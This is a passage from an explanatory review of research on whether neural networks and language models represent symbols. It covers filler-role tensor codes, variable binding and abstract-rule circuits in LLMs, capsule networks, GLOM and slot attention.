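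Edits to GPT-OSS involve more vectors, because each token affects the vectors at later tokens. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet.", McCoy and colleagues had to change the vectors at "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the full stop, in every layer. They tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 0.903.

Some of the edits changed a filler. For example, replacing 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Other edits kept the filler and changed its role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to change the tense of a sentence,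 moving a modifier in this way worked 98.0 per cent of the time for adjectives, 95.8 per cent for relative clauses and 89.2 per cent for prepositional phrases. Moving a letter from one Python list to another worked 95.0 per cent of the time.

Role edits can move "polite" from the tourists to the economists, changing only how the same words are arranged. Strengthening a feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, can't do this.

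Editing only the vector at the word itself worked almost as well for changing a filler, but much less well for changing a role. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly at that word's position and spreads information about the sentence's arrangement over many tokens, whereas a classical program could rearrange a sentence by changing a single expression.

One might suspect that role edits simply move a word a certain number of places along. To check, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences like these:

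- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, they wanted "popular" to describe the librarian instead of the tutor, which moves it from fifth to eighth place. But the librarian is the object of the first sentence, and part of a phrase that describes the object in the second. If the edits only changed a word's position, the edit for one sentence would also work on the other. With prepositional phrases, as here, an edit worked at least 94 per cent of the time on the kind of sentence it was meant for and at most 7 per cent of the time on the other kind. The edits were less specific with relative clauses, where the wrong edit worked up to 61 per cent of the time in one condition. The edits therefore depend on grammatical structure, though linear order probably matters too in some sentences.

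### Pairs the formula has not seen

A close fit doesn't prove that a network binds fillers to roles. The network might have learned an unrelated vector for each pair, such as one for "C in third place" and another for "C in fourth place", and the formula could still fit them. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, each can be a local code, with a single 1 in its own position and 0s elsewhere. Each pair then has its own entry in the table, and W can turn that entry into any vector.

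McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by building a network whose encoder had a random, unrelated vector for every pair. DISCOVER fitted it well, so they needed a different test. They withheld certain pairs from the fitting. For example, the fitting data might include C in other positions and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. The vector for that missing pair can be worked out from the others if the network binds systematically, but not if it stores each pair separately.

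They compared the results with a generous baseline. Take the list A M C D Q W, where A, C and D are in positions withheld for those letters. A formula that had learned only separate pairs could still place M, Q and W. The baseline assumes that it is also given the letters A, C and D and places them at random in the three gaps. There are six possible orders, so it would be right one time in six. For n withheld pairs the baseline is 1/n!, which is 50 per cent for two pairs, 17 per cent for three and 4 per cent for four. For one pair it is 100 per cent, because the letter has only one gap to fill, so the test is informative only with two or more.

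The formula failed this test on the network with random pairs and passed it on a network with a built-in tensor product. It also passed on most of the trained networks, including the middle layers of all seven language models and five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. It did not clearly beat the baseline for transformers that interleaved lists, for arithmetic in GPT-OSS, or for the first layer of some language models.

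Passing often depended on a penalty that pushed the formula to use fewer numbers in its filler and role vectors, making it harder to give each pair its own entry. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength on three of the language models, using examples with five withheld pairs. Accuracy on those examples was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. This dependence is less suspicious because the penalty restricts only the formula and leaves the network's vectors unchanged. The penalty can help the formula find a shared pattern in those vectors but can't create one.

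For arithmetic, the penalty raised accuracy when two pairs were withheld from 8 to 43 per cent, still below the baseline of 50. Arithmetic is an odd exception, since it is the most rule-governed of the six tasks. Editing numbers had worked 97.8 per cent of the time, so successful edits alone don't show that a network binds systematically.

The networks' own training data included all the withheld pairs. The test therefore concerns how a network organises combinations it was trained on, and the same network might still do badly on new ones.

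### Better than the original

In the experiment with full stops, the decoders for complex sentences were more accurate on the formula's vectors than on the real ones, often by a wide margin. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 0.71 with the real vectors and 0.96 with the formula's. This is surprising because the decoder was trained only on real vectors.

McCoy and colleagues explain it by saying that the real vectors only approximate the structure the decoder learned to rely on, while the formula supplied a cleaner version of it. They take this as support for limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems without becoming them.

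Their explanation is plausible, but the formula also has an advantage. It computes its vector from the sentence itself, so if the model's vector has lost the ninth word, the formula's vector still includes it. The score of 0.96 is good evidence that the decoder reads this structure, but it doesn't show that each real vector contained all the words. The formula also drops anything that isn't a sum of contributions from individual words, and what it drops may not be noise, because the vector at a full stop also has to help the model predict what comes next. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the deviations are noise or help networks with the less rule-like parts of language.

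### One code or a family of codes

DISCOVER tests only the roles that researchers give it. The 2020 study used a version that learned its own roles, but in 2026 McCoy and colleagues specified them so that they could focus on how networks encode information rather than what they encode. They also chose tasks that a short symbolic program could do perfectly, mostly using sentences and problems built from templates. No such program exists for ordinary conversation, and nobody knows all the roles that conversation would involve.

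Even a perfect fit doesn't show which code a network uses. Two-sided roles can reproduce left-to-right ones if the number of letters that come after has no effect on a role's vector. DISCOVER also can't distinguish Smolensky's codes from Plate's or from those of the other main vector symbolic architectures, because the formula covers them all. McCoy and colleagues accept this limit because their claim is about what the whole family has in common.

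The study also doesn't explain how a network produces these vectors. A standard transformer has no component that takes the tensor product of a filler and a role, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the transformer computes this product. They compare their work to describing the structure of a feather without studying how feathers grow.

In a follow-up, Zhang and McCoy used the same kind of formula to construct probes that identify the subject, verb or object of a sentence. These were about as accurate as probes trained in the usual way. The subject and object probes shared one set of word vectors, as expected if the models use binding. The formula accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation in the vectors of models designed to represent whole sentences. The figure was lower, at over 60 per cent, for the vectors of full stops in ordinary language models. McCoy is an author of both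 papers, so the follow-up isn't independent confirmation.

The transformer that learned Othello from lists of moves provides some independent evidence. Earlier probes had used 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states (mine, yours or empty). Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced these with one vector for each square, one for each state, and a learned way of binding them. Their probe matched the earlier probes' 99 per cent accuracy with 58 per cent as many adjustable numbers. A standard method of compressing the 192 directions to the same size reached only 85 per cent. The vectors for the squares also partly reproduced the layout of the board. About 60 per cent of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were its neighbours on the board.

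Edits based on this probe changed the model's predicted moves almost exactly as the rules of Othello required, but edits based on the separate directions worked about as well. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore claim only that the directions can be factored into squares and states, not that the model itself represents the board as a tensor product.

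## Do language models bind variables and apply abstract rules?

McCoy and colleagues found that the vectors in language models have roughly the structure of filler-role codes, but they didn't study how a model uses that structure to follow a rule. A classical program would use variables for this, as in the rule that turns (chase ?x ?y) into (flee ?y ?x).

A variable is harder for a network to learn than a name. The word "dog" stands for much the same thing each time, so training can gradually build up a vector for it, whereas a variable stands for whatever fills it. For example, "dog cat dog" and "wug gorp wug" both follow the rule "first, second, first", or ABA. A system that has learned this rule can complete "wug gorp" with "wug" without having seen either word before. The rule concerns only which items are the same, so knowing about dogs and cats doesn't help. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues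 used patterns like these to argue that seven-month-old infants learn rules.

### Three stages in Llama

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models problems like this one, made of random tokens:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The answer is "ks", because the first two lines follow ABA. If they had followed ABB, the answer would have been "ixe". Llama-3.1 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, got 95 per cent of these problems right. Since the tokens were random, the model couldn't rely on associations between them and had to find the rule in the two examples.

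Yang and colleagues traced the answers to three groups of attention heads.

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third item of each example with the two before it. At the second "iac", they attend to the first "iac", because the two match. They bring back mainly that item's position in the line, not the token itself. The vector at the second "iac" then records that this item is the same as the first one, which Yang and colleagues call the variable A.
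2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" work at the end of the problem, where the model has to produce its answer. They attend to the third item of each example and bring back the variable stored there, which is A.
3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" attend from the end of the problem to the item that fills A in the unfinished line, and copy "ks" into the output.

To test the first two stages, they had to separate a variable from the token that fills it. They paired the problem above with one like this:

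```
ilege ^ iac ^ iac
yi ^ ptest ^ ptest
ixe ^ ks ^
```

These examples follow ABB, but their third items are the same as before and the answer is still "ks". Copying the abstraction heads' outputs at the third items from this problem into the first one should change nothing if the heads pass on tokens. If they pass on variables, the copying should replace A with B in the first problem and make the model lean towards "ixe". The model did lean towards "ixe", and copying the outputs of the induction heads at the end of the problem had the same effect.

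To test the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues used two ABA problems that differed only in the order of the last two tokens, so the variable was the same but the answers were different. Copying the heads' outputs from one problem to the other pushed the model towards the first problem's answer.

The attention patterns largely matched this account. In ABB problems, for example, the abstraction heads attended from the third item to the second, and the retrieval heads attended to the second item of the unfinished line. Yang and colleagues also compared each group's outputs across problems. The abstraction and induction heads produced similar outputs mainly when the variable was the same, and the retrieval heads did so mainly when the token was the same. A classifier trained on the outputs of either the abstraction heads or the induction heads could tell ABA from ABB with over 98 per cent accuracy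 on problems with entirely new tokens.

The model also needed these heads. When Yang and colleagues switched off the most important heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off the least important heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost every head in the model was off.

All three groups appeared in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models tested. The older GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and lacked clear abstraction heads. The same three stages also appeared in analogies between strings of letters and those based on synonyms and antonyms, but the heads that mattered for the verbal analogies were largely different from those for ABA. These models seem to contain several versions of the matching procedure, where a classical program would normally use one for all its rules.

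The examples in a problem may mostly activate a mechanism the model already has. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tracked the three stages in three families of models as the number of examples grew from zero to ten. The stages were detectable well before the models were accurate. Copying activity from problems with more examples into problems with only one example raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent.

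### Tying Alice to France

The retrieval heads can fetch "ks" only if the model has recorded that A stands for "ks". Yang and colleagues assumed that models do this with binding identifiers, which *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) had reported in a simpler task. In that task, a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and has to name Bob's city. It may have learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but it has to get the connection between Bob and Thailand from the text.

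Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds the same vector, the identifier, to both members of a pair:

- at "Alice": Alice + id₁
- at "France": France + id₁
- at "Bob": Bob + id₂
- at "Thailand": Thailand + id₂

Each identifier has one version for people and another for countries. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose identifier matches his.

They tested this on a version of LLaMA from 2023. They estimated the difference between the second identifier and the first by averaging over 500 texts, then added this difference to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand". If the proposal is right, France now has Bob's identifier and Thailand has Alice's, so the model should answer wrongly about both people. Accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. When they also swapped the identifiers of Alice and Bob, the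 pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The identifiers also carried over between tasks. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the identifiers with ones they had estimated from texts about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for identifiers from the original task and 33 per cent for guessing. The model therefore seems to use much the same identifiers for people and countries as for shapes and colours. However, they also found one question-answering task in which the model bound things differently.

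Binding by addition works here because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so each sum contains only one thing and one identifier. A single sum of all four vectors would lose the pairings.

### Later corrections

Feng and Steinhardt treated the identifiers as abstract labels. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that they largely record the order of mention, so that Alice is the first person and France the first country. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model can use this order as an address. The model stores one copy of the order information beside the content and another at the position where it will need that content. When the second copy, which acts as a pointer, matches the first, an attention head copies the content to that position. This is close to what Newell meant by access.

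Order of mention works well for two or three pairs but becomes unreliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated it from two other mechanisms with pairs of texts like these:

- First text: Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea. The question is what Tim loves.
- Second text: Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea. The question is what Ann loves.

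Researchers ran the model on two texts. At a layer just before the model retrieves its answer, they replaced the vector at the end of the first text with the one from the end of the second. The new answer depends on what the inserted vector contains.

| Mechanism | What the vector contains | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second person" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
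| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

With 20 pairs or triples in the list, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end but explained only about 20 per cent of the answers in the middle, where its errors tended to fall on neighbouring items. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise and partly compensated for these errors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula that predicted the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every item in the list as equally likely.

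The reflexive result might instead have occurred because the vector already contained the answer "pie". To rule this out, they changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text doesn't mention. The model did not answer "cod" when they replaced the vector at the same layer, but did when they replaced it one layer later. The earlier vector therefore seems to have held a pointer that had nothing to point to in the first text.

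A text may give several facts about each thing, such as where a table was made and where it was designed. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that two 8-billion-parameter models arrange such facts roughly in a grid, with the order of the things along one direction and the order of the relations along the other. Each answer therefore has its own cell. Shifting the relation index by one lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the answer in the next cell.

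These mechanisms still mostly handle one binding per token. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested models on a text that seems to require two: "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." The word "food" has to bind to both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming. Most of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, struggled to say what Bob prepares. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do it, so the limitation doesn't apply to transformers in general.

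Bogdan and Lindsey also found information that a model stored but could use only for some tasks. When Qwen3-32B read descriptions of several characters, its vectors during each description also contained the previous character's traits, in a separate set of directions. The model used these stored traits to tell who came after whom and whether neighbouring characters had conflicting traits, but not to answer a question such as "Is anyone in the story tall?" By contrast, a classical program can usually pass a stored expression to any procedure.

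### Growing the mechanism from scratch

Studies of finished models can't easily show what made these mechanisms develop. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on only the ABA and ABB rules, varying the training data and network design. Each problem gave one example of a rule, then two more tokens, as in "wug gorp wug dax fep", and the network had to supply the final token, here "dax".

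They measured success with a causal intervention. They averaged the vectors at the third token over 1,000 ABA problems and over 1,000 ABB problems built from the same tokens, so that the two averages differed only in the rule. Then they took a new ABA problem and, in every layer, subtracted the ABA average from the vector at its third token and added the ABB average. The answer counted as flipped if the network now output "fep" instead of "dax". The flip rate is the share of problems in which the answer flips, counting changes from ABA to ABB and from ABB to ABA. A high rate means that the network represents the rule separately from the tokens and uses that representation to produce its answer.

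| What they varied | Less diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Tokens that appear in only one role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | two: 5% | ten: 95% |

The result for the number of examples is the least surprising, because networks trained on very few examples failed on new problems anyway. The result for roles is more informative. If "wug" only appears as A, a network can tell from a third token of "wug" that the rule is ABA, without comparing it with the first token. Networks trained on such data were almost perfect on new problems of the same kind, but those with a vocabulary of 100 had learned this shortcut and failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. Networks with much larger vocabularies succeeded, presumably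 because comparing tokens is easier to learn than thousands of separate facts about which token plays which role.

The comparison between two rules and ten is harder to interpret because the ten rules were also longer, with patterns such as ABCBA.

Li and Webb took these measurements when each network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. With small vocabularies, the flip rate eventually rose sharply with further training, so a lack of diversity delayed the mechanism but didn't prevent it. Network size also mattered: with a vocabulary of 50, the flip rate when the network first became accurate was 0 per cent for a 12-layer network and 96 per cent for a two-layer one. The larger network apparently had enough capacity to learn a shortcut that the smaller one couldn't.

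They then removed features of the transformer that might help it process symbols. One version had separate weights for each position, and another used the same vector as query, key and value. Both had flip rates of 100 per cent. A version that replaced the dot product in attention with a small network averaged about 90 per cent. A plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, also reached 100 per cent, but it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer. Li and Webb conclude that the main cause is the diversity of the data, not the architecture.

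A second task, in which the networks had to bind names to attributes, gave similar results. The flip rate for binding identifiers was 100 per cent in both transformers and perceptrons when any token could play either role, but fell to 44 per cent in transformers when every token had a fixed role.

The conclusion about architecture is well supported for these tasks. Yang and colleagues also found that the small transformers developed abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads, and applied the rule with a rotation instead. At the end of the problem, the network's vector holds "dax" in one set of directions and "fep" in another, and the output layer reads only one set, say, the one holding "fep". For ABB, the network answers "fep" without rotating the vector. For ABA, it rotates the vector over several layers until "dax" is in the directions that the output layer reads.

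This works for two rules and two candidates, but it doesn't use a pointer. Li and Webb suspect that a network needs a greater variety of rules to develop the other two stages, though they haven't tested this yet. They also don't know how the perceptron implements its solution.

### Is "symbolic" the right word?

Yang and colleagues call the mechanism in Llama symbolic because its representation of a variable is the same whatever fills the variable, and because the model uses that representation as a pointer to content stored elsewhere. This standard is much stricter than standing for something, which even a thermostat's metal strip can do. ALVINN, the steering network, had no such mechanism. The mechanism in Llama also does the last of a symbol's six jobs, since "ks" is the value of A just as *cats* was the value of ?x.

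One objection is that the representations aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still contain traces of the particular tokens. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model probably implements "an approximate version" of the three stages. In the extended version they leave the question open, because part of each output represents the variable almost independently of the tokens. They add that people also reason better about some contents than others, so requiring perfect abstraction might exclude human reasoning too.

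A more serious objection is that the ABA task can't distinguish a variable from a position. "A" could mean "the first item in the line", in which case the model has learned to copy either the first item or the second. The flip rate has the same weakness, because with only two rules, a network needs just one direction to encode which rule applies, and reversing that direction would flip every answer. It wouldn't need separate representations of A and B that it could use in other rules. The ten-rule experiment partly answers this objection, but its flip test also compared only two rules, ABABA and ABABB.

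The pointers are also less exact than memory addresses, since the positional pointer often leads to the wrong item when the right one is in the middle of a long list.

"Symbolic" is therefore a fair description of what these circuits do in short problems, where they apply a rule to arbitrary items and retrieve the right one. It's harder to defend as a description of the whole model, which uses different heads for different kinds of rule and can't use everything it stores for every purpose. Researchers haven't settled on the word either. The abstract of Wessel's study of the three stages also appears in nearly identical form under another title, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, which uses "compositional" instead of "symbolic".

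## What is a capsule, and can objects in images have symbol-like vectors?

Llama could treat "ks" as the value of A because "ks" arrived as a separate token. An image is a grid of pixels, with nothing to mark where a dog ends and the grass begins. Vision transformers cut images into tokens that are square patches of equal size. One patch may contain part of the dog's ear and part of a tree, and the whole dog may cover 200 patches.

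A classical program could describe an image as a tree in which a scene contains a person, the person has a face, and the face has a nose and a mouth. The program sets aside memory for each node and stores the addresses of the node's parts there. A neural network can't do this, because a unit's function depends on its weights, which change only slowly during training. It can't, for example, turn spare units into a node for the third dog in a picture. Hinton proposed capsules as a way around this limitation.

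### A group of units that outputs a pose

Convolutional networks, the standard image recognisers of the 2010s, apply the same small feature detectors all over an image, then usually keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. This helps a network recognise a nose wherever it is, but discards the nose's exact position. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011) objected in *Transforming Auto-encoders* that identifying a face requires knowing precisely how the nose and mouth are arranged.

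Their alternative was the capsule, a group of units that detects one kind of visual part and outputs a few numbers about it. One number is the probability that the part is present. The others describe its pose, which can include position, size and orientation. If a nose moves three pixels to the right, the probability should stay the same and the horizontal position should rise by three.

A network of 30 capsules learned to shift images of handwritten digits. Its input was an image and the distance to shift it. Each capsule computed a position, the network added the shift to that position, and the capsule used the result to draw its part of the shifted image. This works only if the position tracks something in the image, but the training did not specify what each capsule should track.

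Poses can also be used to recognise whole objects from their parts. If one capsule detects a mouth and another detects a nose, the pose of each can be used to predict the pose of the face, given where mouths and noses sit in faces. There is probably a face if the two predictions agree, which they won't if, for example, the mouth is above the nose.

A capsule's numbers belong together only because they come from the same capsule, so a capsule for noses can't describe two noses at once. Hinton and his co-authors admitted this was a serious weakness, but noted that people also confuse similar shapes that are crowded together.

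### Routing by agreement

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) made capsules famous with *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*. They replaced the separate number for probability by having each capsule output a single vector, whose length gives the probability that the part is present and whose direction gives its pose.

The network has to match each part, represented by a capsule in one layer, to the whole it belongs to, represented by a capsule in the next layer. If uᵢ is the vector of part i, the procedure for each whole j is as follows.

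1. Multiply the part's vector by a learned matrix to predict the whole's vector: pᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ.
2. Divide each part's output among the possible wholes. The shares are cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ), and every b starts at 0, so the shares start out equal.
3. Add up the predictions for each whole, weighted by these shares: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼpᵢⱼ.
4. Shrink the sum to a length below 1 without changing its direction: vⱼ = (|sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²)) × (sⱼ / |sⱼ|).
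5. Add the dot product of pᵢⱼ and vⱼ to bᵢⱼ, then return to step 2.

If a part's prediction for a whole agrees with the other parts' predictions, it has a large dot product with their combined result, so the part sends more of its output to that whole in the next round. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds.

Suppose an image contains a triangle above a curved line, which could be the nose and mouth of a face or the sail and hull of a boat. If the triangle's vector is (0, 0.8) and its matrix for faces has the rows (0, 2.5) and (−2.5, 0), it predicts (2, 0) for the face. The curve also predicts (2, 0) for the face. For the boat, the triangle predicts (2, 0) but the curve predicts (0, 2), because the sail and the hull would have to belong to boats at different angles.

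In the first round, each part sends half of its output to each whole. The sum for the face is (2, 0), whose length of 2 shrinks to 4/5, or 0.8. The sum for the boat is (1, 1), which shrinks to a length of 0.67. Each prediction for the face has a dot product of 1.6 with the face's vector, (0.8, 0), while the dot product for each boat prediction with the boat's vector is 0.94. The share of its output that each part sends to the face therefore rises to e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + e^0.94), or 0.66.

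| Round | Share sent to the face | Length for face | Length for boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.16 |

The matrices represent fixed relations between parts and wholes, much as each matrix in linear relational embedding represented a relation such as "aunt". If the camera tilts, the vectors for the nose, the mouth and the face should all change together, so the same matrices still give predictions that agree. The shares are temporary, because the network computes them afresh for every image. They take the place of the addresses a classical program would store in its tree.

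On single handwritten digits, the capsule network made errors on 0.25 per cent of test images, against 0.39 per cent for a convolutional network with four times as many parameters. On pairs of overlapping digits, the error rates were 5.2 and 8.1 per cent. The capsule network could assign the same pixel to both digits where their strokes crossed. Sabour and colleagues also trained one network of each kind on digits that varied only in position and natural handwriting differences, then tested them on digits that were rotated, stretched or slanted. The capsule network got 79 per cent right and the convolutional network 66 per cent.

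These were good results for 2017, but the images were very simple. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, seven capsule networks together had an error rate of 10.6 per cent, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to the photographs' varied backgrounds, since capsules do better when they can account for everything in the image.

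### Matrix capsules

A year later, the same three researchers separated presence from pose again in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018). Each capsule has one unit for the probability of presence and a four-by-four matrix for the pose. They now considered the earlier shrinking step unprincipled and complained that the earlier measure of agreement barely distinguished a good match from a very good one. Using matrices also reduced the number of values needed to transform one pose into another. Matrix multiplication does this with 16 numbers, whereas transforming one vector of 16 numbers into another takes a grid of 256.

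The new routing method treats each whole as the centre of a cluster of predictions. It alternates between assigning parts to clusters and recomputing each cluster's position and spread. A whole becomes active if its predictions are tightly clustered.

On photographs of toys, the capsule network had an error rate of 1.4 per cent, compared with 2.56 per cent for the best earlier system. To test unfamiliar viewpoints, the researchers stopped training the capsule network when its error rate on familiar viewpoints matched a convolutional network's, at 3.7 per cent. On new viewpoints, the capsule network got 13.5 per cent wrong and the convolutional network 20 per cent. This is some evidence that what the network learned about parts and wholes carries over to new views.

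### Why capsules did not scale

One explanation is that the chips used to speed up neural networks are fast at a few standard operations, and engineers tune the software for those by hand. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, found that capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on these chips. The best workaround was to build them from standard operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey, adds that faster routing wouldn't be enough, because computing the predictions is also slow.

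In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses capsules as an example of an idea that may have lost because it didn't suit the available machines. Hooker likewise argues that classical AI stayed popular for so long partly because the programming languages Lisp and Prolog suited logic. Neural networks need huge numbers of matrix multiplications, and they did badly until researchers began running them on graphics chips designed for video games.

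But slow hardware can't explain why small capsule networks fail to work as intended. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) trained 121 networks of the 2017 kind in various sizes, looked for part-whole trees inside them, and found none. In a typical network with 16 capsules in most layers, a capsule in the second or third layer had, in effect, fewer than two alternatives in the layer above. The routes were nearly the same for every image, whereas a part-whole tree should differ between images. All the lowest capsules were active for every image, so they can't have represented parts that only some images contain.

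Many capsules also died, meaning that their vectors stayed close to zero whatever the image. In the fourth layer, 63 per cent were dead. Mitterreiter and colleagues traced this to the way routing divides outputs. Each part's shares add up to 1 across the wholes, so a whole can receive almost nothing. Its vector is then close to zero, and so is the training signal for its matrices, so it never recovers. Attention avoids this problem because the weights add up to 1 at each position that receives information. Networks that sent equal shares to every whole were more accurate than those that used routing.

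The best capsule system that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find had 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, while the best transformers reached about 91 per cent. The researchers concentrated on the 2017 design, so their results are weaker evidence against matrix capsules.

Hinton later blamed the problems with capsules on giving each type of part its own capsule. A car's headlight and an eye, for example, are both round and come in pairs. If they share a capsule, its pose can't indicate whether the whole is a car or a face, but if they have separate capsules, nothing the network learns about one helps with the other. This lack of sharing is an old weakness of local representation, and it arises here because a part's type is represented by which capsule is active, even though its pose is distributed over several numbers.

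### GLOM: agreement instead of allocation

Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, gave up dedicated capsules. The proposal, called GLOM after the slang for sticking together, puts the same set of general-purpose capsules at every location in the image. Each location has about five vectors, one for each level from small parts up to the whole scene. The meaning of "capsule" had changed a lot since 2011. A capsule could now represent anything, and Hinton defined an embedding as its activity vector.

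In GLOM, two locations belong to the same part if they have the same vector at the part level. Suppose GLOM has converged on these vectors for four locations in a photograph.

| Level | Nostril | Tip of nose | Upper lip | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Part | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (2, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Sub-part | (5, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |

At the object level, the nostril, the tip of the nose and the lip share a vector, forming what Hinton calls an island, which represents the face. At the level below, the nostril and the tip form a smaller island for the nose, and these nested islands are the tree. The network does not need to set aside units for each node, and a different photograph would produce a different tree in the same units.

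To reach this state, GLOM would update every vector repeatedly. The new vector is a weighted average of four things: the old vector, a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, and an average of the vectors at nearby locations on the same level. The last of these uses a simple form of attention, in which the weight that location x gives to location y is

w = exp(β Lₓ · L_y) / Σ_z exp(β Lₓ · L_z)

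Here L is the vector at that level and β controls how selective the attention is. If x has the vector (1, 0), its neighbours have (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and β is 3, the weights are about 0.985 and 0.015. The vector at x therefore moves towards the first neighbour, which it resembles, and the second has almost no effect. Repeating this pulls similar vectors together and leaves a boundary between dissimilar ones.

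Hinton noted that an island's vector plays the same role as a node's address in classical AI, but unlike an address, it isn't arbitrary. To get from a face to its nose, a classical program follows a stored pointer. GLOM would feed the face's vector and a location into a network that computes which part of the face is there. This makes regular structures easy to represent. A centipede's many legs add little to what the network must learn, as long as any changes in them along the body are predictable.

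Hinton argued that the seemingly wasteful copying of a face's vector to every location in the face is needed while the network is still working out which locations belong together, because each location can hold a blend of the vectors it might adopt.

Hinton begins his abstract by warning that the paper "does not describe a working system", and Modi and Rawat (2026) write in *Modern GLOM* that an implementation has remained elusive. Their group had reported islands of agreement in a video transformer trained only to recognise what videos show, but they now say it was wrong to assume that a transformer's layers naturally encode part-whole trees. They describe an earlier system of theirs as a potential implementation, but it collapsed when they used several levels. They therefore propose to encode the relation between a part and a whole as a fixed angle between the two vectors. They leave the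 measurements for a later paper.

### One vector for each object

Slot attention is less ambitious than capsules and works much better. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) gave a network a small set of vectors called slots, each meant to describe one object. Unlike a capsule, a slot isn't tied to any type of object. The researchers compared slots to object files, psychology's term for the temporary records people are thought to keep of things they see.

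A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. The slots start with random values so that otherwise identical slots can become different. Each slot produces a query and each feature vector a key, as in a transformer. In ordinary attention, each query's weights add up to 1 over all the keys, but in slot attention, each feature vector's weights add up to 1 over all the slots, so the slots compete for it. If a patch of red has scores of 3 with one slot and 1 with the other, its weights are 88 and 12 per cent. Each slot then uses its weights to average the features and updates its vector with the result. The process repeats, typically three times.

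The network is trained without object labels. It has to reconstruct the image by drawing each slot separately and combining the drawings, and describing an object in one slot is easier than spreading the description over several.

Locatello and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the resulting regions matched the true objects. A perfect match scores 100 per cent, and chance would give 0. On computer-generated scenes of simple solids, slot attention scored 98.8 per cent, excluding the background. A version that computed the slots with an ordinary network, without competition, scored 60.4 per cent. Since all slots use the same learned weights, the researchers could add more slots after training to handle scenes with more objects.

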